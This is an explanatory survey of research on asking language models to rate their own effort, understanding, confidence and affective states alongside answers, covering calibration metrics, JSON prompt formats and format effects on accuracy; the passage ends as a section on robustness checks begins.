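# Asking language models to rate their own effort, understanding and confidence alongside their answers

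## What is a self-rating, and how is it checked against the answer?

A self-rating is a number or phrase that a language model gives about its own work on a task. For example, a model asked to answer a chemistry question and rate its work from 1 to 10 might give an answer, then rate its effort 7, its understanding 9 and its confidence 8. A researcher can check the answer against an answer key, but has no key to check whether the effort was really a 7. The researcher can instead collect thousands of answers and compare the ratings for right answers with those for wrong ones. If wrong answers tend to come with higher effort or lower confidence ratings, the ratings carry information about errors, whether or not anything inside the model resembles effort.

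Self-ratings are of practical interest because people ask language models medical and legal questions and cannot check every reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one gives some warning when it is wrong. Most research on such warnings has dealt with a single rating, confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models for seven ratings with every answer, across 38 tasks, and compared how well each rating predicted errors. They use the ratings only as predictors and leave open whether a model observes anything about itself when it writes "effort 7".

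The main experiments use post-task ratings, which the model gives after writing its answer. A pre-task rating comes before the answer, when the model has seen only the question.

### Stated confidence, token probabilities and behaviour

Confidence is the only dimension with obvious alternatives to a written rating. Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "8 out of 10", "80%" or "almost certain". Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Since the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th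 root, where T is the number of tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add behavioural signals. A model may hedge, express doubt unasked or refuse to answer, and readers take these as signs of how sure it is.

These signals can disagree, partly because they apply to different things. A token probability applies to a particular string of words. If a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.5 and "George Washington" 0.4, neither string looks very likely, though together they give the same claim a probability of 0.9. A string can also look likely when its claim is false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it. Stated confidence is at least supposed to be about the claim. It is also all that many users can get, because companies often sell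 access to a model's text without its token probabilities.

Ratings of effort or pleasantness are like stated confidence in that the model writes them as text, and only when asked. Stated confidence can be compared with the probability the model assigned to its answer, but the model computes no standard quantity for effort or pleasantness that a researcher could compare with a rating of 6.

### From token probabilities to written numbers

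Research leading to these ratings began with token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest models' probabilities for the letters agreed well with how often those letters were right. For open questions, which have no lettered options, the model first wrote an answer and was then asked whether that answer was true or false. The researchers measured the probability of the word "True" and called it P(True). This measure worked better when the model also saw several other answers it had written. The researchers also trained an extra output layer to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They called this measure P(IK), for "I know", and it was an early form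 of today's pre-task ratings. The model did not write either measure as a number for a reader.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 of its own answers to arithmetic problems, each labelled with a confidence, given as a number or one of five words. The label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that kind of problem. They concede that this can mark "10 × 10 = 100" as doubtful merely because the model gets most two-digit multiplication wrong. After training on only addition and subtraction, the model rated its answers to other kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, its stated confidence had a squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, lower being better), against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer.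 On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse than token probability, 15.5 against 10.4, and about the same as giving one fixed number every time, which scored 15.3. GPT-3 therefore learned to state a useful confidence, but only on some of the new kinds of question.

A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for their confidence without first training them to give it. They tested the chat models ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shapes a model towards answers that people prefer and tends to make its token probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. The confidence the models stated often matched their accuracy better than those probabilities did. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the calibration error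 (defined below) was 0.078 with the model's own probabilities and 0.024 with its stated confidence. However, many of these models did not expose their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them coarsely by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They also tried twenty repetitions with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement.

Xiong and colleagues then tested a wider range of prompts on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that the written numbers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They separately measured whether the numbers matched actual accuracy and whether right answers got higher numbers than wrong ones. Suitable prompts considerably reduced the mismatch with accuracy, but it remained hard to tell right answers from wrong ones by their numbers.

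### Where the other dimensions come from

Ratings of things other than confidence appeared occasionally before 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) includes a questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to manage tasks. The model rates itself from 0 to 100 on six broad categories of request. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of self-awareness in language models, includes 18 questions based on the MSAS, a self-report scale from research on human metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Both ask a model about itself in general, so the results are easy to compare with human questionnaires but hard to check. *AwarenessBench* treats higher self-reported scores as often indicating stronger metacognition, but a model that overrates itself would also score high, and the questionnaire has no right answers that would reveal this.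 Bhattacharyya and colleagues attach every rating to a specific answer, so each rating can be compared with whether that answer is right or wrong.

They took their dimensions from cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that people feel emotions such as anger, fear or guilt according to how they interpret a situation, and that this interpretation has several separable parts. In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) describe their 1985 test of the idea. They proposed eight dimensions of appraisal: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attentional activity, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacle. Subjects recalled a time when they had felt one of 15 emotions and rated the situation along these dimensions. The ratings yielded six independent dimensions. Pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention and certainty remained as proposed, while responsibility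 and control recombined into two others, whether a person (oneself or someone else) caused the events and whether impersonal circumstances did. Almost every emotion had its own pattern. Fear, for instance, went with high uncertainty, and boredom with low attention.

Only two of the seven ratings, effort and pleasantness, have the same names as dimensions on that 1985 list. Understanding comes from certainty, by which Ellsworth and Smith meant certainty about what is happening. Their 1988 subjects recalled times when they were certain or uncertain in this sense. Ability comes from the part of appraisal theory concerned with coping, that is, whether a person can deal with the situation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace self-esteem and goal relevance to both the original appraisal theory and later versions of it.

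Self-ratings also draw on educational psychology, where researchers have long asked learners to rate their own work. Cognitive load theory starts from the limited capacity of human working memory, and its researchers ask people to rate how much mental effort they put into a problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues borrow this literature's distinction between the effort a task demands and the effort a solver invests. They ask about invested effort because it depends on the solver as well as the task. Demanded effort is close to plain difficulty, which a model could estimate by recognising a hard-looking question. For understanding, they cite work on comprehension monitoring, the habit of noticing when one has stopped following a text. This work includes the "illusion of knowing", in which skilled adult readers believe they have understood a passage when they have not. For ability, they cite the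 "feeling of knowing", a person's sense that an answer is in memory even before it comes to mind.

The table gives the seven dimensions as Bhattacharyya and colleagues use them, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Dimension | What the model rates | Meaning of a 10 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | how much effort it spent on the task | extremely high effort | competence |
| Understanding | how well it understood the problem | understood it very well | competence |
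| Ability | how able it was to solve the task | great ability | competence |
| Confidence | how sure it is that its solution is correct | absolutely sure | grouped alongside competence |
| Pleasantness | how pleasant the task was | highly pleasant | affective |
| Self-esteem | how the task affected its self-esteem | extremely positive effect | affective |
| Goal | whether the task hindered or helped its goals | helped it reach them | affective |

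Unlike the other ratings in this list, a high effort rating presumably suggests a worse answer, so researchers reverse it before scoring. The three affective scales run from bad to good, so a rating near the middle means roughly "no effect". Bhattacharyya and colleagues deliberately did not explain in the prompt what self-esteem or a goal would be for a language model, because they wanted each model's default response.

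This psychological research did not establish that the new ratings would predict errors. Appraisal theorists wanted to explain which emotion a person feels, not whether their answer is correct. Human studies that compared the ratings as predictors of performance had mixed results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoch and colleagues in which people's confidence predicted success on short logic tasks better than their effort ratings did, while effort ratings better predicted the time taken.

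### Deciding which answers are right

Every measure in the rest of this section uses the rating and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The verdict is often less clear-cut than the rating. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's choice with the key. Bhattacharyya and colleagues check code by running it. For the harder set of programming problems, they record the share of test cases the code passes and use 0.5 as the cutoff between right and wrong. They use the same cutoff for a text-simplification task, which is scored by word overlap with a reference text. For some free-text answers, they use another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, as judge. Tian and colleagues likewise had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference.

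Mistakes in checking answers directly affect the results. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept only an exact match with the reference answer, which they note may be stricter than the original scoring. A correct answer in an unexpected form counts as an error, so a model that was rightly confident in it looks overconfident.

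### Ten answers, scored by hand

Take ten answers by an imaginary model, six right and four wrong, with these ratings:

| | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Effort | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The most common measure of how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings separate the answers no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

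Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. For confidence, the right answer has the higher rating in 10 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 6. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (10 + 4) / 24, or 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. For effort, the lower rating is the favourable one. The right answer has the lower rating in 19 pairs, the two tie in 2, and the wrong answer has the lower rating in 3, so the AUROC is 20 / 24, or 0.83. Ties account for much of confidence's low score. A model that uses only the top few points of the scale gives the same rating to both answers in many pairs.

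Calibration is how well the ratings match accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. AUROC doesn't measure this. The crudest check compares average confidence with accuracy. Here, mean confidence is 9.0 out of 10, or 0.90, and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.30.

An average can hide errors that cancel, so researchers usually sort the answers into groups, or bins, by rating and measure the gap in each one. The expected calibration error, ECE, is the average of those gaps, each weighted by the number of answers in its bin:

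$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{mean rating}_k\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_k the number in bin k. With one bin for each confidence value, the bins for 10, 9, 8 and 7 hold three, five, one and one answers. Their accuracies are 2/3, 3/5, 1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.34. With all ten answers in a single bin, it is 0.30. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two weaknesses of the measure, among others: it depends on the bins, and papers seldom justify their choice of bins. The formula also varies, which makes ECEs from different papers even harder to compare. Kadavath and colleagues average the absolute gaps, whereas Tian and colleagues describe squaring them.

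### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, from weather forecasting, avoids bins. It treats each rating as a forecast f between 0 and 1, sets the outcome o to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences. Lower is better. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by giving true probabilities, which ECE does not guarantee. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a standard way of splitting the score in three:

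$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(f_i-o_i)^2 \;=\; \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar f_k-\bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o\,(1-\bar o)$$

A bar over a symbol means an average, taken over bin k if the symbol has a subscript and over all answers if it doesn't. The split is exact when all the ratings within each bin are equal, and approximate otherwise.

- The **calibration** term is the squared gap between ratings and actual accuracy, bin by bin. Smaller is better.
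- **Resolution** measures how much actual accuracy differs between groups of answers with different ratings. It enters with a minus sign, so larger is better.
- **Uncertainty** depends only on the overall share of right answers. No rating can change it, and it is the same for every dimension of a given model on given tasks.

The confidence ratings for the ten answers have a Brier score of 0.318, made up of 0.131 for calibration, minus 0.053 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty. Taken at face value, that is worse than the 0.240 a model would have scored by writing 0.6 every time, which gives no information about which answers are right.

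Now lower every confidence rating by 3, so that 10 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 4.

| Measure | Confidence as given | Every rating 3 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating ÷ 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gap from accuracy of 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| ECE, one bin per value | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| Resolution | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The gap disappears and the Brier score drops below 0.240, but the AUROC and resolution don't change, because the answers stay in the same order. The example also shows how little we can conclude from ten answers. Nearly all of the resolution comes from the two bins with a single answer each, where accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues aim for bins of roughly equal size and exclude any with fewer than ten answers when they compute ECE.

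Researchers disagree about which kind of measure deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether the numbers are meaningful. Tian and colleagues criticise ECE because a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% gets a perfect score. Which measure matters more depends largely on who will use the rating. Someone with a few hundred marked answers can correct inflated numbers afterwards. Tian and colleagues do so by fitting a single parameter, which lowers GPT-4's calibration error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 0.201 to 0.084. This kind of correction does not change the order of the answers, so it cannot fix a rating that ranks them badly. Inflation is the main problem for a lone user reading "9 out of 10", who has no marked answers to correct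 it with.

### Turning effort into a probability

Calibration measures require a probability of success. A confidence rating divided by ten at least looks like one, but an effort rating does not. Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply min-max scaling to each dimension, so the lowest rating becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall in between. They also reverse the effort ratings, so that lower effort gives a higher score. If the lowest and highest ratings are those the model actually gave, the effort ratings of 2 to 8 in the example stretch to fill the range from 0 to 1. The mean reversed effort is then 0.55, which underestimates the accuracy by 0.05.

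Part of this difference comes from the scaling, though. If confidence is scaled the same way, with 7 as 0 and 10 as 1, its mean falls from 0.90 to 0.67 and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07, even though the ratings themselves haven't changed. Scaling this way would also completely hide a uniform inflation of every rating. In real data, it leaves the scale unchanged for a model that occasionally gives a 1 and a 10, but stretches the ratings of a model that never goes below 7. Comparisons of calibration between effort and confidence therefore depend partly on the choice of scaling, which doesn't affect comparisons of AUROC because it preserves the order of the ratings.

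### Selective accuracy and added information

Later sections also use two other measures. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on only the questions the model chose to answer, or on those a researcher keeps because of their ratings. Keeping the three answers with confidence 10 gives two right out of three, while keeping the three with the lowest effort gives three out of three. Plotting selective accuracy against the share of answers kept, which papers call coverage, gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the rating picks out reliable answers. Tian and colleagues report this area as "AUC", which is easy to confuse with AUROC. The area rises with the model's overall accuracy, so a value of 0.5 does not mark chance as it does for AUROC.

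The other measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², helps when one wants to know what a second rating adds to the first. It begins with logistic regression, a standard method that turns one or more ratings into a predicted chance of a right answer. The log-likelihood of such a model adds up the logarithms of the chances it gave to what actually happened. It is negative, and closer to zero means a better fit. Pseudo-R² compares the fit with that of a model that ignores the ratings and predicts the overall accuracy every time:

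$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{log-likelihood with the ratings}}{\text{log-likelihood without them}}$$

In the ten-answer example, predicting 0.6 every time gives a log-likelihood of −6.73. Confidence improves this only to −6.47, a pseudo-R² of 0.04, while effort alone reaches −4.74, a pseudo-R² of 0.30. Pseudo-R² is not a share of variance, as R² is in ordinary regression, so 0.30 does not mean "30% explained". A regression with both ratings cannot fit worse than one with effort alone, so adding effort to confidence raises pseudo-R² by at least 0.26. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report this increase over confidence for each of the other six dimensions. Even a useless extra rating will usually improve the fit a little on the answers at hand, so they run a likelihood-ratio test on each increase to see whether it is larger than chance would produce.

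## How are the ratings asked for, and what does a strict JSON format do?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues collect an answer and all seven ratings in one reply. Their message to the model starts by announcing a task and some questions about it. It then presents the task, a request to describe in words what the model feels while solving it, and the seven rating questions, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Next is a template for the reply in JSON, a plain-text format that names every value so that a program can find it. The template describes both ends of each scale beside the rating's name. The message ends with a warning that the format is mandatory and that the model will be "strictly penalized" for deviating from it. No penalty is actually applied, because the researchers are testing finished models, not training them.

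Suppose the task is to name the element with atomic number 50. A reply in the required form might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "answer": "tin",
  "emotion": "Calm. This is a familiar fact.",
  "effort": 1,
  "understand": 10,
  "pleasantness": 7,
  "goal": 8,
  "ability": 10,
  "esteem": 6,
  "confidence": 10
}
```

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not use the "emotion" text in their analyses, but it comes before every rating in the template, so a model that has just described frustration may give ratings that match. They put the ratings in random order, except that confidence always comes last so that it cannot influence the others. The others can still influence confidence, because the model has already written six ratings of the same piece of work.

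The template doesn't define its terms, and for some replies it is unclear what a model's effort could refer to. If a model works through a problem at length before answering, effort could at least refer to the amount of work it did, which varies and can be counted in tokens. But a model that immediately writes "tin" has done about as much computation as for any other one-word answer to a message of that length.

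### Why the order of the fields matters

A language model produces text from left to right, and each token can depend only on the text before it. The order of the fields in a JSON object therefore matters while the model is writing, although it makes no difference to a program that reads the object. If "answer" comes first, every rating can depend on the answer, but if "confidence" comes first, that rating can depend only on the question. In their experiments on declining to answer, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the ratings first when they want pre-task ratings.

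Some models have a separate reasoning phase, in which they write out their working, often hidden from the user, before they begin the reply. Such a model may have solved the task by the time it writes the first field, so a rating that comes before "answer" is not necessarily a forecast. The 12 models in the study include some with this phase and some without. Qwen 3 30B, for example, appears in a reasoning version and in an instruction-following version without the phase.

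Putting the answer first puts a model without a reasoning phase at a disadvantage. If the task is to add up a long restaurant bill, the total has to come right after the word "answer", with no room for intermediate sums. The model could put its working inside the answer field, but on many of the tasks the researchers accept only an exact match with the key. This order can easily arise by accident, as an older experiment shows. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words and to reply with two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. When they switched on JSON mode, an option that guarantees valid JSON, the model put the answer before the reasoning in every reply. The reasoning came too late to help, and accuracy was much lower than when they only asked for JSON in the prompt.

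Researchers sometimes use field names to set the order in which a model gives its answers. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models mark educational assessments and report their confidence in a field called "3_Confidence". The "3" is there to make the model write its score and justification first.

### Other ways to ask

Other studies use quite different formats, most of them for confidence alone.

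| Format | What the model writes | Does it see the rating request before it answers? |
|---|---|---|
| One JSON object | the answer, then the ratings | yes |
| Second call | the answer, then a rating in a new reply | no |
| Tagged fields | reasoning, answer and confidence, each between labelled tags | depends on where the request comes |
| Confidence per option | one option, then a number for every option | yes |
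| Top-k | several guesses, each with its own confidence | yes |
| Confidence per sentence | a long answer with a number after each sentence | yes |

Asking for the rating in a second call takes more compute, but the request cannot affect an answer the model has already given. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a second message to request a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else, and a program reads the number after the final marker "Confidence:". In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the question comes as the next turn of the same conversation. The researchers look at the probability the model assigns to every percentage from 0 to 100 rather than taking a single number, which also shows whether the probability is split between, say, 60% and 95%.

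*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) combines both approaches. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 first give an answer and a confidence rating in one JSON reply. In a second call, they estimate the probability that this answer is true. In three more calls, they answer the question afresh, to check how often the new answers agree with the original. The researchers also ask for confidence again in two other wordings while keeping the answers fixed. In a one-reply format, a new wording can change both the answer and the rating, which makes it hard to tell why the rating moved.

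Tagged fields give a model room to reason before it answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) have small models write their reasoning between one pair of tags and their answer between another. A follow-up question then asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 between a third pair. This lets a model without a built-in reasoning phase reason in its visible output, and its confidence can depend on everything it has written.

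In two formats, the model rates the alternatives as well as its chosen answer. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give models multiple-choice questions about images and ask for one option, followed by a JSON object with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each option. The numbers need not add up to 100, so a model can rate several options as plausible or all of them as unlikely. When a question has no listed options, the top-k format has the model list its own guesses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare their ratings with confidence prompts that include a four-guess version of this format. Neither format extends easily to effort, because a model can have a different confidence in each option but works on the question as a whole.

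A single number is also of little use for a long answer in which one sentence is wrong. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They prefer numbers to phrases such as "I believe" because a program can easily read a number and apply a cutoff.

Phrases are easier to process if the model has to pick from a fixed list. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees its earlier answer and chooses one of ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, stands for 0.6 to 0.7. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tried a ten-phrase scale, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent", and converted the phrases back to numbers from 1 to 10. For two of the dimensions, a phrase does not mean the same thing as the number in the same position.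 A goal rating of 1 on the numeric scale means that the task hindered the model's goals, while "not at all" means only that the task did not help. The self-esteem scale also loses its negative half when phrases replace numbers.

### Getting the numbers out of the reply

A standard program can read a JSON object only if the format is exactly right, and models often add extra text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes the usual faults in a task based on doctors' notes. Some models wrapped the object in the marks that display text as computer code, and others added a helpful remark before or after it. The Mistral model made neither mistake. The DeepSeek and Phi models added the code marks consistently, and GPT-OSS 20B did so occasionally. These faults are easy to repair, since a slightly more tolerant program can remove everything outside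 the braces.

A length limit can also make the JSON incomplete by cutting off a reply before its closing brace. In the seven-rating template, such a reply would usually still contain the answer but would lose the confidence rating, which comes last.

When a reply contains a malformed JSON object, Dang and colleagues use a pattern search to find pairs of option labels and numbers. They change any number outside the range from 0 to 100 to the nearest limit. If an option has no number, they assign it a 50 and record that the value was missing. They do this to avoid silently discarding examples, but a 50 is not neutral when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

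The ten answers from the previous section show how much this can matter. One of the wrong answers had a confidence of 10, and the AUROC for confidence was 0.58. If that rating had been unreadable and a program had replaced it with a 5, the wrong answer would have had the lowest confidence of all, and the AUROC would have risen to 0.79. If the researcher had dropped the answer instead, the AUROC would have been 0.72. In both cases, confidence would seem to predict errors better, although the model had reported nothing new. This is a risk if models break the format more often on questions they get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count valid responses, and they left out the result for LLaMA 3.2 3B on one group of tasks because fewer than 25 remained.

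A program can also read the reply correctly and still misjudge the answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, exact matching marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's 100 answers as wrong. An audit found that four of the 14 were right and excluded one disputed question about the origin of French fries. When so few answers are marked wrong, four marking mistakes can easily change how well a rating seems to predict errors.

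Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in one part of the seven-rating study. On MoralBench, a test of moral judgement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got only one of 43 comparison questions right when it had to answer every question. Guessing between two options would get about 21 right. It seems more likely that the exact-match check did not recognise the form of the model's answers than that its choices differed from the answer key almost every time.

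### Do format restrictions make answers worse?

Tam and colleagues compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML, two other structured formats, on five models current in 2024. The structured formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, most of all on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers specified the fields instead of asking for JSON in any form, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 75% to 49%. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it kept the models to the permitted answers.

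They argue that unreadable replies are not the main reason for such drops. This fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced unreadable JSON on GSM8K only 0.13% of the time, but the figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 60%, so broken JSON probably accounts for most of that model's drop.

A format restriction can affect a model in two ways. The prompt can ask for the format, which gives the model one more thing to attend to. Software can also enforce the format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format while the model writes. After the characters `"effort":`, it might allow only a number. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects in six open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and logic tasks and four formats, including JSON. Every model's average accuracy fell.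 The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss in accuracy to enforcement instead. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, about 4.4 on GPT-OSS 20B and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because most of the loss from enforcement was on Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, and enforcement lowered its accuracy by only a point or two in each. The size of the loss seems to depend on the model.

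Enforcing a format makes replies readable, but a readable reply can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) stresses this danger for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In tests by Lee and colleagues, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, while accuracy slipped from 57% to 56%. When they enforced XML on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", and its accuracy fell by 59 points. Enforcing JSON did not reduce its accuracy on the same problems.

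Newer closed models did better in this study. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average when the researchers asked for a format without enforcing it. But Fan (2026) found a very large loss for one of the same models on hard competition mathematics in *Capacity, Not Format*. Fan added a version that asked for the same details in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of longer instructions.

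| Model | Step-by-step answer | Same details in prose | Same details in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two studies asked for very different JSON. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas, such as one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's schema had fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a check, and the final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often ran into the length limit while filling these in, which explains much of its drop. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as high. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% with free text, 51% with JSON mode and no prescribed fields, and 34% with the long list of fields. More of the loss therefore comes from the number of fields a model has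 to fill in than from the JSON format itself.

Fan interprets these results to mean that a format does harm only when the task brings the model close to its limits. Consistent with this, all the models did about equally well with and without JSON on the easier GSM8K problems, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The AIME drop is weaker evidence than the drops in the table because it is a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

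In both studies, the remedy is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. In Fan's study, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues separately tested a second call that only reformats the answer and a reasoning phase before the formatted reply. For Qwen3 8B, the four formats lowered mathematics accuracy by an average of 8 points without a reasoning phase. With one, accuracy was a point higher than for free text. However, the reasoning phase made results significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons, while the second call did so in only two.

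These numbers do not transfer directly to the seven-rating prompt, because most of the tests asked for reasoning before the answer and the template of Bhattacharyya and colleagues has no reasoning field. Its extra fields come after the answer, so they cannot use up space that the answer needs, but a model without a reasoning phase has to answer immediately. In the nearest comparison, which is an extreme one, Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through function calling, in which the model fills in values for software to use. In practice the model wrote no working, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The drop should be much smaller on tasks that need little working, such as naming an element.

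A strict JSON format can also make a model look more overconfident than it would in ordinary use. A model may be able to solve a problem when it writes out its working but fail when it can't. If its confidence reflects what it can do with working, but it has to answer without any, its confidence will be too high. Among the models in the seven-rating study, this is most likely to affect the instruction-following versions without a reasoning phase, all of which are open-weight. When one of these models seems to judge itself less accurately than a closed model, the format may be part of the reason.

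### Does asking for ratings change the answers?

The model reads the rating questions before it answers, so they could change its answers. For confidence, two direct tests found almost no effect. *Darmok* (2026), named after a system for solving cryptic crosswords, compares two versions of a prompt on 463 clues with a Gemini and a Claude model. One version asked the model to score and justify its confidence, and the other left this out. Accuracy hardly changed. Some answers differed between the versions, but answers also differ between runs of the same prompt, which agreed on 347 of 359 clues in one check. Asking for the answer alone, without an explanation or a confidence rating, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on Gemini and 2.1 points on Claude, though the drop on Claude could be due to chance. So asking for an explanation probably improved accuracy more than asking for a rating did.

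The other test, in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), covers eight tasks. Removing the confidence request left accuracy unchanged there too, but it modestly shifted the probabilities that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, gave their answers. A study that compares stated confidence with token probabilities from the same reply should allow for this shift.

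Training can make the effect much larger. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to state a confidence that matched how often it solved each problem. When the confidence question came after the answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. When the request came before the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and it fell sharply unless the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original way of answering. They say the confidence in this version comes before the reasoning, but the template they print still has the confidence tag at the end. The harm may therefore come from the early request as much as from writing the rating first. Because they changed the model's weights, the result does not show that the same request in a prompt would lower the accuracy of a model without this training.

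None of these experiments tests how asking a model to rate its effort, self-esteem or pleasantness, or to describe a feeling, affects its answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran a version of their prompt with one rating at a time, but they used it to compare the ratings, not the accuracy of the answers. It is still unknown whether a model solves problems differently when it has to report on its self-esteem. A simple, direct test would be to give the same models the same tasks with a template that contains only the "answer" field.

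## Do the ratings hold when the scale, wording or context changes?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran two checks, because their findings would apply only to their one prompt if models gave quite different ratings in another format. In one check, ten phrases replaced the numbers. In the other, each prompt asked for a single rating, so each question took seven prompts.

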